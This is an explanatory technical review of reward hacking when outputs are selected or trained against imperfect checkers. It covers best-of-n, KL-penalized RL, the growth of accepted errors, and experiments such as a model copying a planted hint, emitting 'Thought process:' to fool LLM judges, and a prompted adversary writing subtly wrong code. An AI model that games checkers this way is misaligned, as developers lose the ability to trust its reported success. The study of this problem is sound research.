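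They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the scorer. The network saw only GSM8K training questions. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard is a collection of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
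| Score with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it elsewhere. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so using its scores made results worse.

In one example, a question said that Raymond did half as much laundry as Sarah, but a long, orderly answer halved David's amount instead and got the wrong result. The reward model ranked this answer first of 1,000. With the caution penalty it fell to 996th, but it had also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from a preference for the expected format. The penalty is also small or absent for errors that the generator makes often, because they look familiar.

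### Is best-of-n optimal?

Gui and colleagues had already proved that best-of-n is essentially optimal when outputs are ranked by their true score. They measured optimality by win rate, the chance that a delivered output beats a fresh draw from the original generator. For best-of-n, the win rate is n/(n + 1), within one percentage point of the highest any method could achieve at the same KL divergence. With an imperfect scorer, their proof shows only that best-of-n is an efficient way to raise the scorer's own rating.

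Sriraman and Block find that, even with an imperfect scorer, best-of-n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the developer chooses n well. Huang and colleagues find cases unfavourable to best-of-n because they measure the average true score instead. Those cases depend on rare outputs whose true scores are far from the scorer's estimates. Such outputs hardly affect the win rate, which counts every loss the same, whether the output is disastrous or slightly disappointing. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and colleagues also find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

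Win rate is a reasonable measure for chat responses, where people compare answers without an absolute scale. It is a poor measure for a developer mainly worried about a rare output that does serious damage. According to both papers, performance can fall if n is too large.

### Using the cap

The cap is useful for rare failures because it doesn't depend on the checker. Suppose a developer has good evidence that a fixed generator produces some dangerous output at most once in a million attempts, and can tolerate it in one in 10,000 selected outputs. Then best-of-100 stays within that limit, even with a scorer that always ranks the dangerous output highest. Getting that evidence is hard, because it takes about three million draws without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million.

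The cap applies to each selection separately. The robots that Khattar and colleagues studied chose a new sequence of movements every five steps, up to 40 times in a run. If a dangerous movement has probability at most ε at each choice, the chance of at least one dangerous movement in a run could be as high as 40 · n · ε.

The cap doesn't usefully limit common errors. In the running example, 70% of programs are wrong, so the cap is above 100% with just two draws. A scorer that always ranked wrong programs above correct ones would select a wrong program 91% of the time with two draws and more than 99.99% of the time with ten.

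## What changes when the generator learns from the verdicts?

In the simplest case, training on a checker's verdicts has the same effect as filtering outputs with them, so training doesn't by itself make accepted errors more common. The effects differ when the checker gives graded scores, or when training on one output changes how often the generator produces others.

### Pass/fail verdicts and a perfect copier

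In an idealized case, the generator can copy any mix of programs perfectly. It writes a huge number of programs and learns to write the ones that pass the test suite, in the proportions in which they passed. In the running example, it now writes the same mix that rejection sampling delivers. If the suite gives a program the same verdict every time, all of these programs pass the next round too, so the suite removes nothing more and the error share is still 12.8% after a hundred rounds.

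*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that filtering preserves the relative odds of any two accepted outputs. If one passing program was twice as likely as another before filtering, it is still twice as likely afterwards. Filtering therefore raises the probability of a correct program and of an incorrect program that passes the checker by the same factor.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, in reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, the basic policy-gradient update points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the accepted outputs alone. They also compared GRPO, which makes rejected outputs less likely, with a method that learns only from accepted ones. On a set of science questions, the two methods gave a similar trade-off between learning the new task and losing older skills.

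The error share stays constant on each task, but the overall share across tasks can still change. A perfect copier would learn to pass on every task, including hard ones where only wrong programs pass. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, its overall error share would be 52%, the same as for rejection sampling with unlimited draws.

Repetition does matter if verdicts vary from run to run. Each round then works like another run of the suite on the same programs, and removes more of the errors that pass less often than correct programs do. But an error that passes more often than correct programs do can become more common. If correct programs pass 95% of the time and programs with a certain error always pass, the ratio of these faulty programs to correct ones grows by about 5% each round. If there was one faulty program for every 300 correct ones at the start, the two would be equally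 common after about 111 rounds.

### Graded scores compound

If the checker ranks outputs by score, the generator can keep changing in every round. As before, let F be the chance that an output scores no higher than a given level. Best-of-n changes this chance to Fⁿ. If the generator then learns to match the distribution of selected outputs exactly, a second round changes Fⁿ to (Fⁿ)ⁿ. If this repeats, the chance after k rounds is F to the power nᵏ, so k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵏ.

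Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this fact to train language models. Their method teaches a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, then repeats the process from the improved model, so that a small n has the effect of a large one. A single selection can make an error at most n times as likely, but k rounds raise that limit to nᵏ. The table shows an error that starts at one in a million outputs and always gets the highest score:

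| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | Share of outputs with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.0004% |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 0.1% |
| 8 | best-of-65,536 | 6.3% |
| 9 | best-of-262,144 | 23% |
| 10 | best-of-1,048,576 | 65% |
| 11 | best-of-4,194,304 | 98% |

The error is hard to notice for most of this process. After five rounds, a developer who read 500 outputs would probably not see it once, but after eleven, it appears in nearly every output.

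Compounding also affects the earlier scorer that gave its top 1% of scores only to wrong outputs. With repeated rounds of best-of-4 training, accuracy peaks at 79% after two rounds and falls almost to zero after five. A trial that stopped after two rounds would wrongly suggest that more training would help.

The 2020 paper *An operator view of policy gradient methods* describes a similar effect for rewards in general. It treats each round of training as multiplying every output's probability by its reward, then finding the closest distribution that the generator can represent. With positive rewards and perfect copying, k rounds multiply the probability by the reward to the power k, before rescaling. Over 50 rounds, the probability of a wrong answer that scores 1.0 therefore grows by a factor of 194 relative to that of a correct answer that scores 0.9. With pass/fail rewards, an accepted output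 has a reward of 1, so its probability is multiplied by 1 before rescaling, however many rounds are run.

Real training copies the selected outputs imperfectly. A round of 40,000 draws has only a 4% chance of containing a one-in-a-million error, so a generator that reproduced only its training examples would usually lose that error in the first round. Gui and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly, but in their experiments it improved the generator only marginally. Ten rounds of this fine-tuning may therefore have much less effect than best-of-1,048,576 selection.

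### Penalizing distance from the start

Developers often limit how far training can move a generator by subtracting a penalty from the average score. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the starting generator, where β is a number that the developer chooses. The best possible generator under this objective is again a reweighting of the original:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting probability of output y, r(y) is its score, and ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to sum to one. In a short proof, Dymetman shows that the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained generator and this distribution, so the objective is highest when the two are identical.

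The exponential makes the result very sensitive to β. Halving β squares the factor by which an extra point of score raises an output's odds. The last column of the table shows an error that starts at one in a million and scores one point higher than everything else:

| β | Factor for one extra point | Share of outputs with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
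| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

These figures describe the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it. They also depend on the size of the score gap. At β = 0.1, an error that scores three points higher gains a factor of about ten trillion.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, so it ignores the size of the gap between their scores. Sessa and colleagues show that it matches the penalized optimum when the reward is the logarithm of an output's percentile and β is 1/(n − 1). On that scale, the top output scores only about 0.01 more than one at the 99th percentile, however far apart their original scores are.

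With pass/fail rewards, the penalized optimum again leaves the error share alone. Every accepted output gains the same factor, exp(1/β), relative to the rejected ones. If s is the starting pass rate, the new pass rate is

s · exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s · exp(1/β))

In the running example, with a fixed verdict for each program, a β of 0.34 gives a pass rate of 90% and a β of 0.19 gives 99%. The error share is 12.8% in both cases. Dymetman proves that the optimum approaches the mix produced by filtering as β approaches zero.

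Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtains a similar result for GRPO with this penalty. GRPO rescales rewards according to the current pass rate, so the factor changes between iterations, but within each iteration it is the same for all accepted outputs. If each iteration reaches its optimum and β is 1, the pass rate in the running example rises from 33% to 80% after one iteration and 96% after five, according to Mroueh's formula. The error share again stays at 12.8%.

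### Where perfect copying breaks down

A real generator can't represent every possible mix of outputs. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, which 9 of the 27 sequences do. The generator chooses each symbol using only the one before it. Because it can't use the first symbol when it chooses the third, it can't reproduce the mix that filtering would produce.

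With β = 0.2, the trained generator put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could write by repeating the previous symbol. Filtering would have given the other six accepted sequences about half of the probability. With β = 0.05, the trained generator put 99.3% on 000 alone. The stronger push for acceptance at lower β made the generator concentrate on the accepted outputs it could write most reliably.

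In this example, every accepted sequence is correct. When the checker accepts some errors, the same process could push the share of errors towards zero or towards 100%, depending on which outputs are easiest to produce consistently. A shortcut that passes the checker on every task could have an advantage over correct solutions that differ from task to task.

Ordinary gradient updates can also change the error share of a generator that is able to represent every mix. The simplest case has three possible outputs, one correct, one accepted error and one rejected, and a separate adjustable number for each. A softmax, which exponentiates the numbers and rescales them, turns them into probabilities. Moya and colleagues show that the log odds of the error against the correct output change at the rate

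(1 − s) · (P_error − P_correct)

where P stands for the current probability of each output and s for the pass rate. The more common of the two accepted outputs gains, because the generator samples it more often and so adjusts its number more. On a task where errors make up 12.8% of accepted outputs, their share falls. On a task where they make up 60%, it rises.

Rad and colleagues find the same pattern among different correct solutions. In their model of GRPO, the solution most common at the start eventually crowds out the others, although all earn the same reward. The solutions' relative odds would stay constant if each update instead included a KL penalty for moving away from the current generator.

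### Rewarding one output raises others

A language model has shared weights instead of a separate number for each output, so rewarding one program can make another more likely, even one the model has never written.

In a small model, each program has a list of features, and the generator's score for a program is the weighted sum of its features. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Rewarding program y moves the weights along y's features, measured from the generator's average. This changes the score of another program y′ in proportion to the dot product of their features, φ(y) · φ(y′), which is large when the two programs have strong features in common.

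For example, the first feature might be how often a program returns a value of the right type, and the second how often it catches a failure and returns a default value. A correct program has features (1, 1). An accepted error that returns a default value for nearly every failure has features (1, 3). Rewarding the correct program raises its score by 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 units and the error's score by 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4 units.

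If each update raises the error's log odds by 0.1, the error goes from one in a million to one in a thousand after about 69 updates. A generator that writes fresh programs in every round will then start to produce it, the suite will pass it, and training will reward the error directly. With different features, the same reward could have made the error rarer, and the verdict doesn't determine which happens.

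### When does the error share grow?

Moya and colleagues derive a condition that covers any differentiable generator. They divide outputs into correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, and assume for now that the checker accepts every correct output. For each group, they take the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly raises the log of the group's total probability. We call these directions v_C, v_E and v_R, respectively.

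The derivation tracks the log odds z = log(q/(1 − q)), which rise and fall with the error share q:

1. If training moves the weights in direction g, z changes at the rate (v_E − v_C) · g.
2. Training follows the gradient of the pass rate s. Correct outputs and accepted errors contribute to it in proportion to their shares, so g = s · [(1 − q) · v_C + q · v_E].
3. The three groups' probabilities always add up to one, so raising the pass rate means lowering the probability of rejected outputs. This gives a second expression, g = −(1 − s) · v_R.
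4. Combining the two expressions gives g = s(1 − s) · [(v_C − v_R) + q · (v_E − v_C)].

Substituting this into the first step gives the rate at which z changes:

s(1 − s) · [(v_E − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + q · |v_E − v_C|²]

The factor in front is positive as long as the checker accepts some outputs and rejects others, so the error share grows exactly when the sum in square brackets is positive.

The first term is called correctness-to-hack leakage. The direction v_C − v_R favours correct outputs over rejected ones, and v_E − v_C favours accepted errors over correct outputs. If the two directions point broadly the same way, the term is positive, and what the generator learns from correct outputs helps accepted errors even more than it helps correct outputs, as happened with the programs that returned default values. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the term is negative and holds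 the errors back.

The second term is the hack bias. Accepted errors also receive rewards, and they make up a fraction q of the accepted outputs the generator learns from. Their contribution always pushes towards more errors, and it gets stronger as q grows, provided the directions stay the same. An increase in q can therefore make further increases more likely.

For the generator with three separate numbers, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. Their sum is positive when q is above one half, which matches the earlier formula. Shared features can raise, lower or remove this threshold.

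### Starting from error shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5

Moya and colleagues tested the condition on contextual bandits, simplified learning problems in which the generator chooses one output from a fixed list for each prompt. They used eight prompts, each with 16 correct outputs, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected outputs. Each output had four numerical features, and the generator had one weight per feature.

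The first feature averaged 1 for accepted outputs, both correct and erroneous, and 0 for rejected ones. The second averaged −1 for accepted correct outputs, +1 for accepted errors, and −0.5 for rejected outputs. At the start, these values give a leakage of −1 and a hack bias of 4q, so the error share should grow if it begins above 0.25.

All three runs started with a pass rate of two thirds:

| Starting error share | Hack bias | Bias plus leakage | Probability of a correct output during training |
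|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |

The pass rate s rose in every run. The probability of a correct output is s(1 − q), so it can rise even as the error share q grows, if s rises fast enough. This happened at the start of the middle run, when the rising pass rate added correct outputs more than five times as fast as the growing error share removed them. Leakage stayed close to −1 while the hack bias increased, and correctness eventually fell.

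Another experiment kept the starting error share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected outputs. Correctness rose briefly and then fell with a leakage of +1, but rose over the whole range tested with a leakage of −3. A developer therefore can't predict from the accepted outputs alone whether training will raise or lower correctness.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on examples that were 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers the checker would accept, and 40% answers it would reject.

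Before training, correct answers and errors that passed the check were equally common, so filtering the model's outputs would have delivered correct answers half the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the check on 99.4% of test prompts but answered only 2.2% correctly. Without shared weights, the errors and correct answers should have gained equally. The researchers repeated the run with five random seeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Copying the hint may have been easier to learn than the task itself because it is a single rule that passes the check on every prompt. The researchers designed the hint for this purpose and taught the model to make the error beforehand, so the run is weak evidence of how often such shifts occur in ordinary training.

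### How far the theory reaches

The growth condition applies only to a single moment because the three directions change as the generator learns, so an error share that is growing now may shrink later. The derivation also uses exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples and often adds clipping, adaptive step sizes or a KL penalty. In the bandits, larger steps changed the results only slightly, but those updates still used exact gradients.

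In the running example, the suite rejects one correct program in twenty, which violates the assumption that the checker accepts every correct output. The growth condition still holds if v_C refers only to the correct programs that pass. However, the total share of correct programs can fall even while the share of accepted errors falls, because training may remove correct programs that the suite rejects.

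The condition is hard to use in practice because calculating q and v_E requires knowing which accepted outputs are wrong. Simpler measures can mislead. Rad and colleagues predict that errors will die out whenever correct outputs pass more often than wrong ones, but they assume that every wrong output has the same chance of passing. An error that always passes receives as much reward as a correct program, even if other errors rarely pass. Egashira and colleagues found that checkers' overall error rates were a poor guide to whether training would be delayed, level off or collapse.

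The share of false positives also does not always grow with real test suites. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training runs in three model families, using suites with naturally occurring gaps. The share stayed flat in two families and drifted downwards in the third. Doubling the length of training did not change the flat result. Perfect copying would keep the share constant, but a slow decline could also look flat over runs of this length.

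### Reweighting and inventing

A trained model is still technically a reweighting of the original. In the mathematical family that Gui and colleagues describe, an output's weight depends only on its score, but this no longer holds when the model shares parameters across outputs. In the bandits, training changed the relative odds of correct outputs and accepted errors even though their scores were identical.

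Selection needs a number of draws proportional to an error's rarity, while the number of training steps needed to make the error common can grow only with the logarithm of its rarity. Best-of-n needs about a billion draws to have a good chance of finding a one-in-a-billion output. Fifteen rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect if the generator learns to copy each round's selected outputs perfectly. About 200 updates are also enough if similar outputs keep earning rewards and each update raises the error's log odds by 0.1.

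This easier route relies on compounding, generalization and fresh sampling, and a developer can remove some of these. If verdicts are pass/fail and the generator perfectly copies the outputs that pass, nothing compounds after the first round. A generator with a separate number for each output can't generalize, so rewards for similar outputs don't raise the probability of an error it never produces. Training on one fixed pool from the original generator removes fresh sampling. Generalization could still make an error outside that pool more common, but the checker would never evaluate it, so it would receive no rewards of its own.

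Training on a model's current outputs can also keep it close to where it started, so removing fresh sampling may let it move further away. Shenfeld and colleagues found that methods using fresh outputs reached the same accuracy on science questions with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model than methods trained on a fixed set of answers from another source.

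## What happens when the same checker is used for selection and for training?

A direct comparison of selection and training requires the same checker, starting generator and tasks for both, with a true score measured after each. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports such a test, run at OpenAI. The language models it used are now several generations old, but later work still uses its design and curves.

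### A reward model as the true score

Human ratings are expensive, and fitting a curve takes a great many of them. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model stand in for the human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its score counted as the true score by definition. The experiment had four steps:

1. A generator wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair, which produced 100,000 comparisons.
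3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the gold model's choices. Each then served as a fixed checker.
4. Best-of-n selected responses by proxy score, or reinforcement learning trained the generator to raise it. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on them.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator:

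Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original generator. α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. A larger β means an earlier decline, and larger proxy models had smaller β.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and its gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Since the KL divergence is d squared, the gain reaches zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

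Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data well, without deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but it does seem to describe more than one kind of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the true score, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

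### Equal KL divergence, unequal pressure

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n at first and lost less later. From these curves alone, training might seem the gentler way to use a checker.

However, KL divergence counts every change in the generator, including those that don't affect the score, such as a shift towards a different greeting. Other changes add little KL divergence but alter the score a lot. Best-of-n changes probabilities only according to score, while training also makes incidental changes. KL divergence also grows with the logarithm of the number of draws in best-of-n, whereas in these training runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence works well for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing different methods.

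The two methods looked much more alike when their gold scores were plotted against the proxy score, which both methods try to raise. With this fixed checker, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold but reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. The danger in training is that nothing marks the peak, so a run that continues will pass it. Best-of-n needs about 2.7 times as many draws for each extra unit of KL divergence, so developers usually stop sooner.

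A gold reward model is also an easier standard than human judgment in one respect. It belongs to the same family of models as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, and the experiment can't detect shared errors.

A more recent experiment found a single curve for two methods. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It compared best-of-n with policy tilting, which reweights a generator's outputs by an exponential of their score, as in the penalized optimum described earlier. For both, performance grew roughly in proportion to

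√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Performance stops improving once K reaches about log M, leaving out constants, and doubling that limit means squaring the number of comparisons. Both methods reweight outputs by score alone. The shared curve therefore supports the view that the differences Gao and colleagues saw come from the incidental changes in real training, though it doesn't test this directly.

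### Selection, search and training against frozen checkers

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested frozen checkers in more ways, but the checkers and tasks varied between experiments, so the results can only be compared roughly. Their simplest tasks used tiny programs made of four arithmetic instructions. A program's true score was the fraction of eight inputs on which it gave the right output. The checker predicted this score without running the program, based on which instructions appeared and which pairs were adjacent. It had learned to do this from 1,000 labelled programs per task.

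Under best-of-n, the true score of the selected program rose until about 512 draws and then fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Selecting programs by running them reached 0.83. Reddy and Karmakar then replaced the random draws with a directed search. At each of 250 steps, the search made 16 slightly different versions of a program and moved to the one with the highest predicted score. It got stuck within about 15 steps, at programs that the checker overrated and whose true scores averaged 0.18.

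The directed search did no worse than best-of-n here, even though each new program depended on earlier verdicts. The same was true in a larger set of programs with ten instructions. With the weaker of two checkers, best-of-4,096 ended at 0.18, while searches against a frozen checker ended at about 0.21. But the searches left large gaps, of 0.26 to 0.28, between predicted and true scores. With the stronger checker, best-of-n was still improving at 4,096 draws, so selecting with an imperfect checker does not necessarily make the true score fall.

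Reddy and Karmakar also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs for MBPP and HumanEval, and asked two models to score the programs without running them. They measured the true score of the selected program as a fraction of the best available in the same pool. With Haiku as the judge, this fraction fell on MBPP from 0.84 with 2 draws to 0.73 with 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be due to chance. The fraction can fall without the selected programs getting worse, because the best program in a larger pool is also better.

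### A prompted adversary and an honest pool

One result from these experiments appears to support the opposite view, that selection is the greater danger. Reddy and Karmakar asked a model to write subtly wrong code that the judge would accept. The attempt failed, mostly because the code was correct, with an average true score of 0.84, about the same as honest attempts. They then showed a model the judge's score after each of four revisions. The judge's score fell from 0.68 to 0.57, and the true score fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

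The honest samples already contained programs that the judge badly overrated. When the most overrated of 32 samples was chosen for each problem, the judge's score averaged 0.53 above the true score, whereas for the instructed adversary it averaged 0.21 below. For 13% of the problems where samples differed in quality, at least one program scored 0.8 or more with the judge and 0.2 or less on the tests. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the real pressure on such judges comes from selection, not persuasion.

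The comparison is uneven. Finding the most overrated program requires the test results, which best-of-n doesn't have. Best-of-n picks the program with the highest judge score, and that program is often correct, as the fraction of 0.73 at 32 draws shows. The +0.53 is therefore the worst case in an honest pool, not what a developer selecting from it would get. Also, a model's failure to fool a judge after four revisions is weak evidence about what a model would do after thousands of weight updates.

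In the training experiment, the true score did collapse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO for 400 steps on MBPP problems, with rewards from a frozen checker that scored code using only its surface features and structure. The checker's score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true score peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, by which time the model was writing fragments about 17 tokens long. A matching run rewarded by real test results ended at a true score of 0.46, down from a peak of 0.69, so the checker did not cause all of the drop.

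This was a single run, and a checker of this type also fails when used for selection. When Reddy and Karmakar used a surface-feature checker to pick among human-written Python programs, the selected program achieved 33% of the best available score with 4 candidates and under 2% with 256. The training run shows that training can destroy a generator's ability when the checker is very weak, but a developer would have done badly using that checker for selection too.

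### How much does training add to filtering?

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies language models that judge answers without an answer key, using their verdicts both for selection and for training. In the main training experiment, Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions and judged its own answers. Direct preference optimization then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers to the same question. Zhou kept accuracy low by requiring short answers without visible reasoning.

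After two rounds, the share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. An untrained copy of the judge showed a similar rise on a smaller sample, so the answers had changed, not only the judge. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the answer key, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy didn't grow, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

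Filtering alone would raise the pass rate among delivered wrong answers to 100%, because it delivers only accepted answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is a fairer comparison. Based on Zhou's rates for one run, a developer who filtered the original model's answers would have received wrong ones about 72% of the time, compared with about 79% for accepted answers from the trained model. Training was worse than filtering in this run, but most of the problem was already present in the judge's verdicts on the original answers.

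Zhou then left the generator unchanged and used best-of-n on programming problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as both generator and judge. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the true pass rate of the selected programs rose only from 27% to 29%, but the gap between it and the judge's pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. With 16 candidates, at least two thirds of the programs the judge accepted were wrong, up from at least two fifths with one candidate.

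Since the judge's verdicts were pass or fail, this growth has the same cause as the rising error share in the earlier example with easy and hard tasks. A large gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth therefore doesn't by itself show that a generator has learned anything.

The training result also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs showed the inflation, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

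### An accurate checker that training exploited

Developers usually choose a checker by testing it on a fixed set of answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tests predict what happens in training. They started with software that compares mathematical answers using fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it rejected many correct answers in unusual formats. They therefore used a small language model to recheck the answers it rejected.

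For that second opinion they compared an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version fine-tuned for checking. On answers that the rules had rejected, the two performed as follows, averaged over four datasets:

| Second checker | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 68% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned model | 73% | 62% |

The fine-tuned model was better on both measures, but the order reversed in training. In the best results from each run, a 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the ordinary model, 55.6% with the fine-tuned one, and 55.0% with the rules alone. With the fine-tuned checker, the reward later kept rising without a matching improvement in GPT-4o's verdicts, which the researchers used as the standard. Gupta and Joshi place the divergence at about step 450.

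Huang, Zeng and colleagues then tried simple tricks on the checkers, such as empty characters and garbled text. All the checkers that wrote out reasoning before their verdict were easy to fool, fine-tuned or not. The ordinary model was therefore vulnerable too, although the generator didn't exploit it during the run. Checkers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and training with one of them showed no exploitation. A run without exploitation doesn't show that a checker has no blind spots, because the generator may have failed to find them.

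Accuracy on fixed answers doesn't reveal such blind spots because ordinary generators rarely write garbled text in place of an answer. For the same reason, the fine-tuned checker might still have been better for selecting among a few ordinary answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues didn't test this, but they did measure the checker separately on answers that generators normally write, which is relevant to selection, and on answers that training might lead them to write, which is relevant to training.

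### Ninety-four per cent "Thought process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, used as a judge, accepted a response consisting only of a punctuation mark up to 35% of the time. Two large open-weight models accepted "Thought process:" with nothing after it in 60% to 90% of cases. According to Gupta and Joshi, training against a judge with this weakness led the generator to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

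If half of all outputs pass, a pass/fail filter can at most double the share of any one of them. For 94% of the delivered responses to be "Thought process:", the original generator would have had to write it at least 47% of the time, and no ordinary generator does that. This is the clearest case in which training produced a failure that filtering the original outputs could not have.

It is also an extreme example of the general shortcut described earlier, because one short response can pass on any question.

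### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite, so developers give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel that had no role in training.

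Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The panel can make mistakes, but requiring all three to agree makes the count conservative.

| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
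| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of wrong credits may have risen because the generator learned to write responses that the weak judge wrongly credits, or because it ran out of real improvements to make. The share alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, since it would also go from 39% to 65% if wrong credits stayed at 39 per check while correct ones fell from 61 to 21. Training with the weak judge did eventually hurt performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong judge, scores were still rising at the last checkpoint.

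Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In the most common kind, a third of the total, the criterion asked for two things and the response supplied only one. The mix of mistakes barely changed throughout training and was nearly identical for the two judges, though the weak one made about seven times as many. This is more consistent with the generator's existing faults becoming more frequent than with it discovering a new way to exploit the judge.

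The judge that did better on fixed responses also did better in training, unlike the fine-tuned checker in the mathematics experiments. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. But even a strong judge can't make up for a poor rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise.

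### Training with an exact true score

The experiments with fine-tuned checkers and rubrics used other models as the standard of correctness, and those models can be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calculated the true score exactly. Its tasks used software rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the request's target. A model had to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out which features mattered. The true score rewards citing those features and penalizes citing others.

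They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with this exact score and with deliberately flawed versions. They also measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half a mistake. They did this before training for every checker in the table except the one with a language model, which they audited after the training runs. The model's true score began at 0.73. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two runs:

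| What the checker rewards | Worse explanation preferred | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact true score | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Citing the features that matter, with no penalty for extras | 13% | 0.69 |
| Only the correct allow-or-block decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| The true score, with 15% of features misread at random | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
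| The true score, with 30% of features misread at random | 31% | 0.64 |
| The true score, with a language model reading the citations | 9% | 0.87 |

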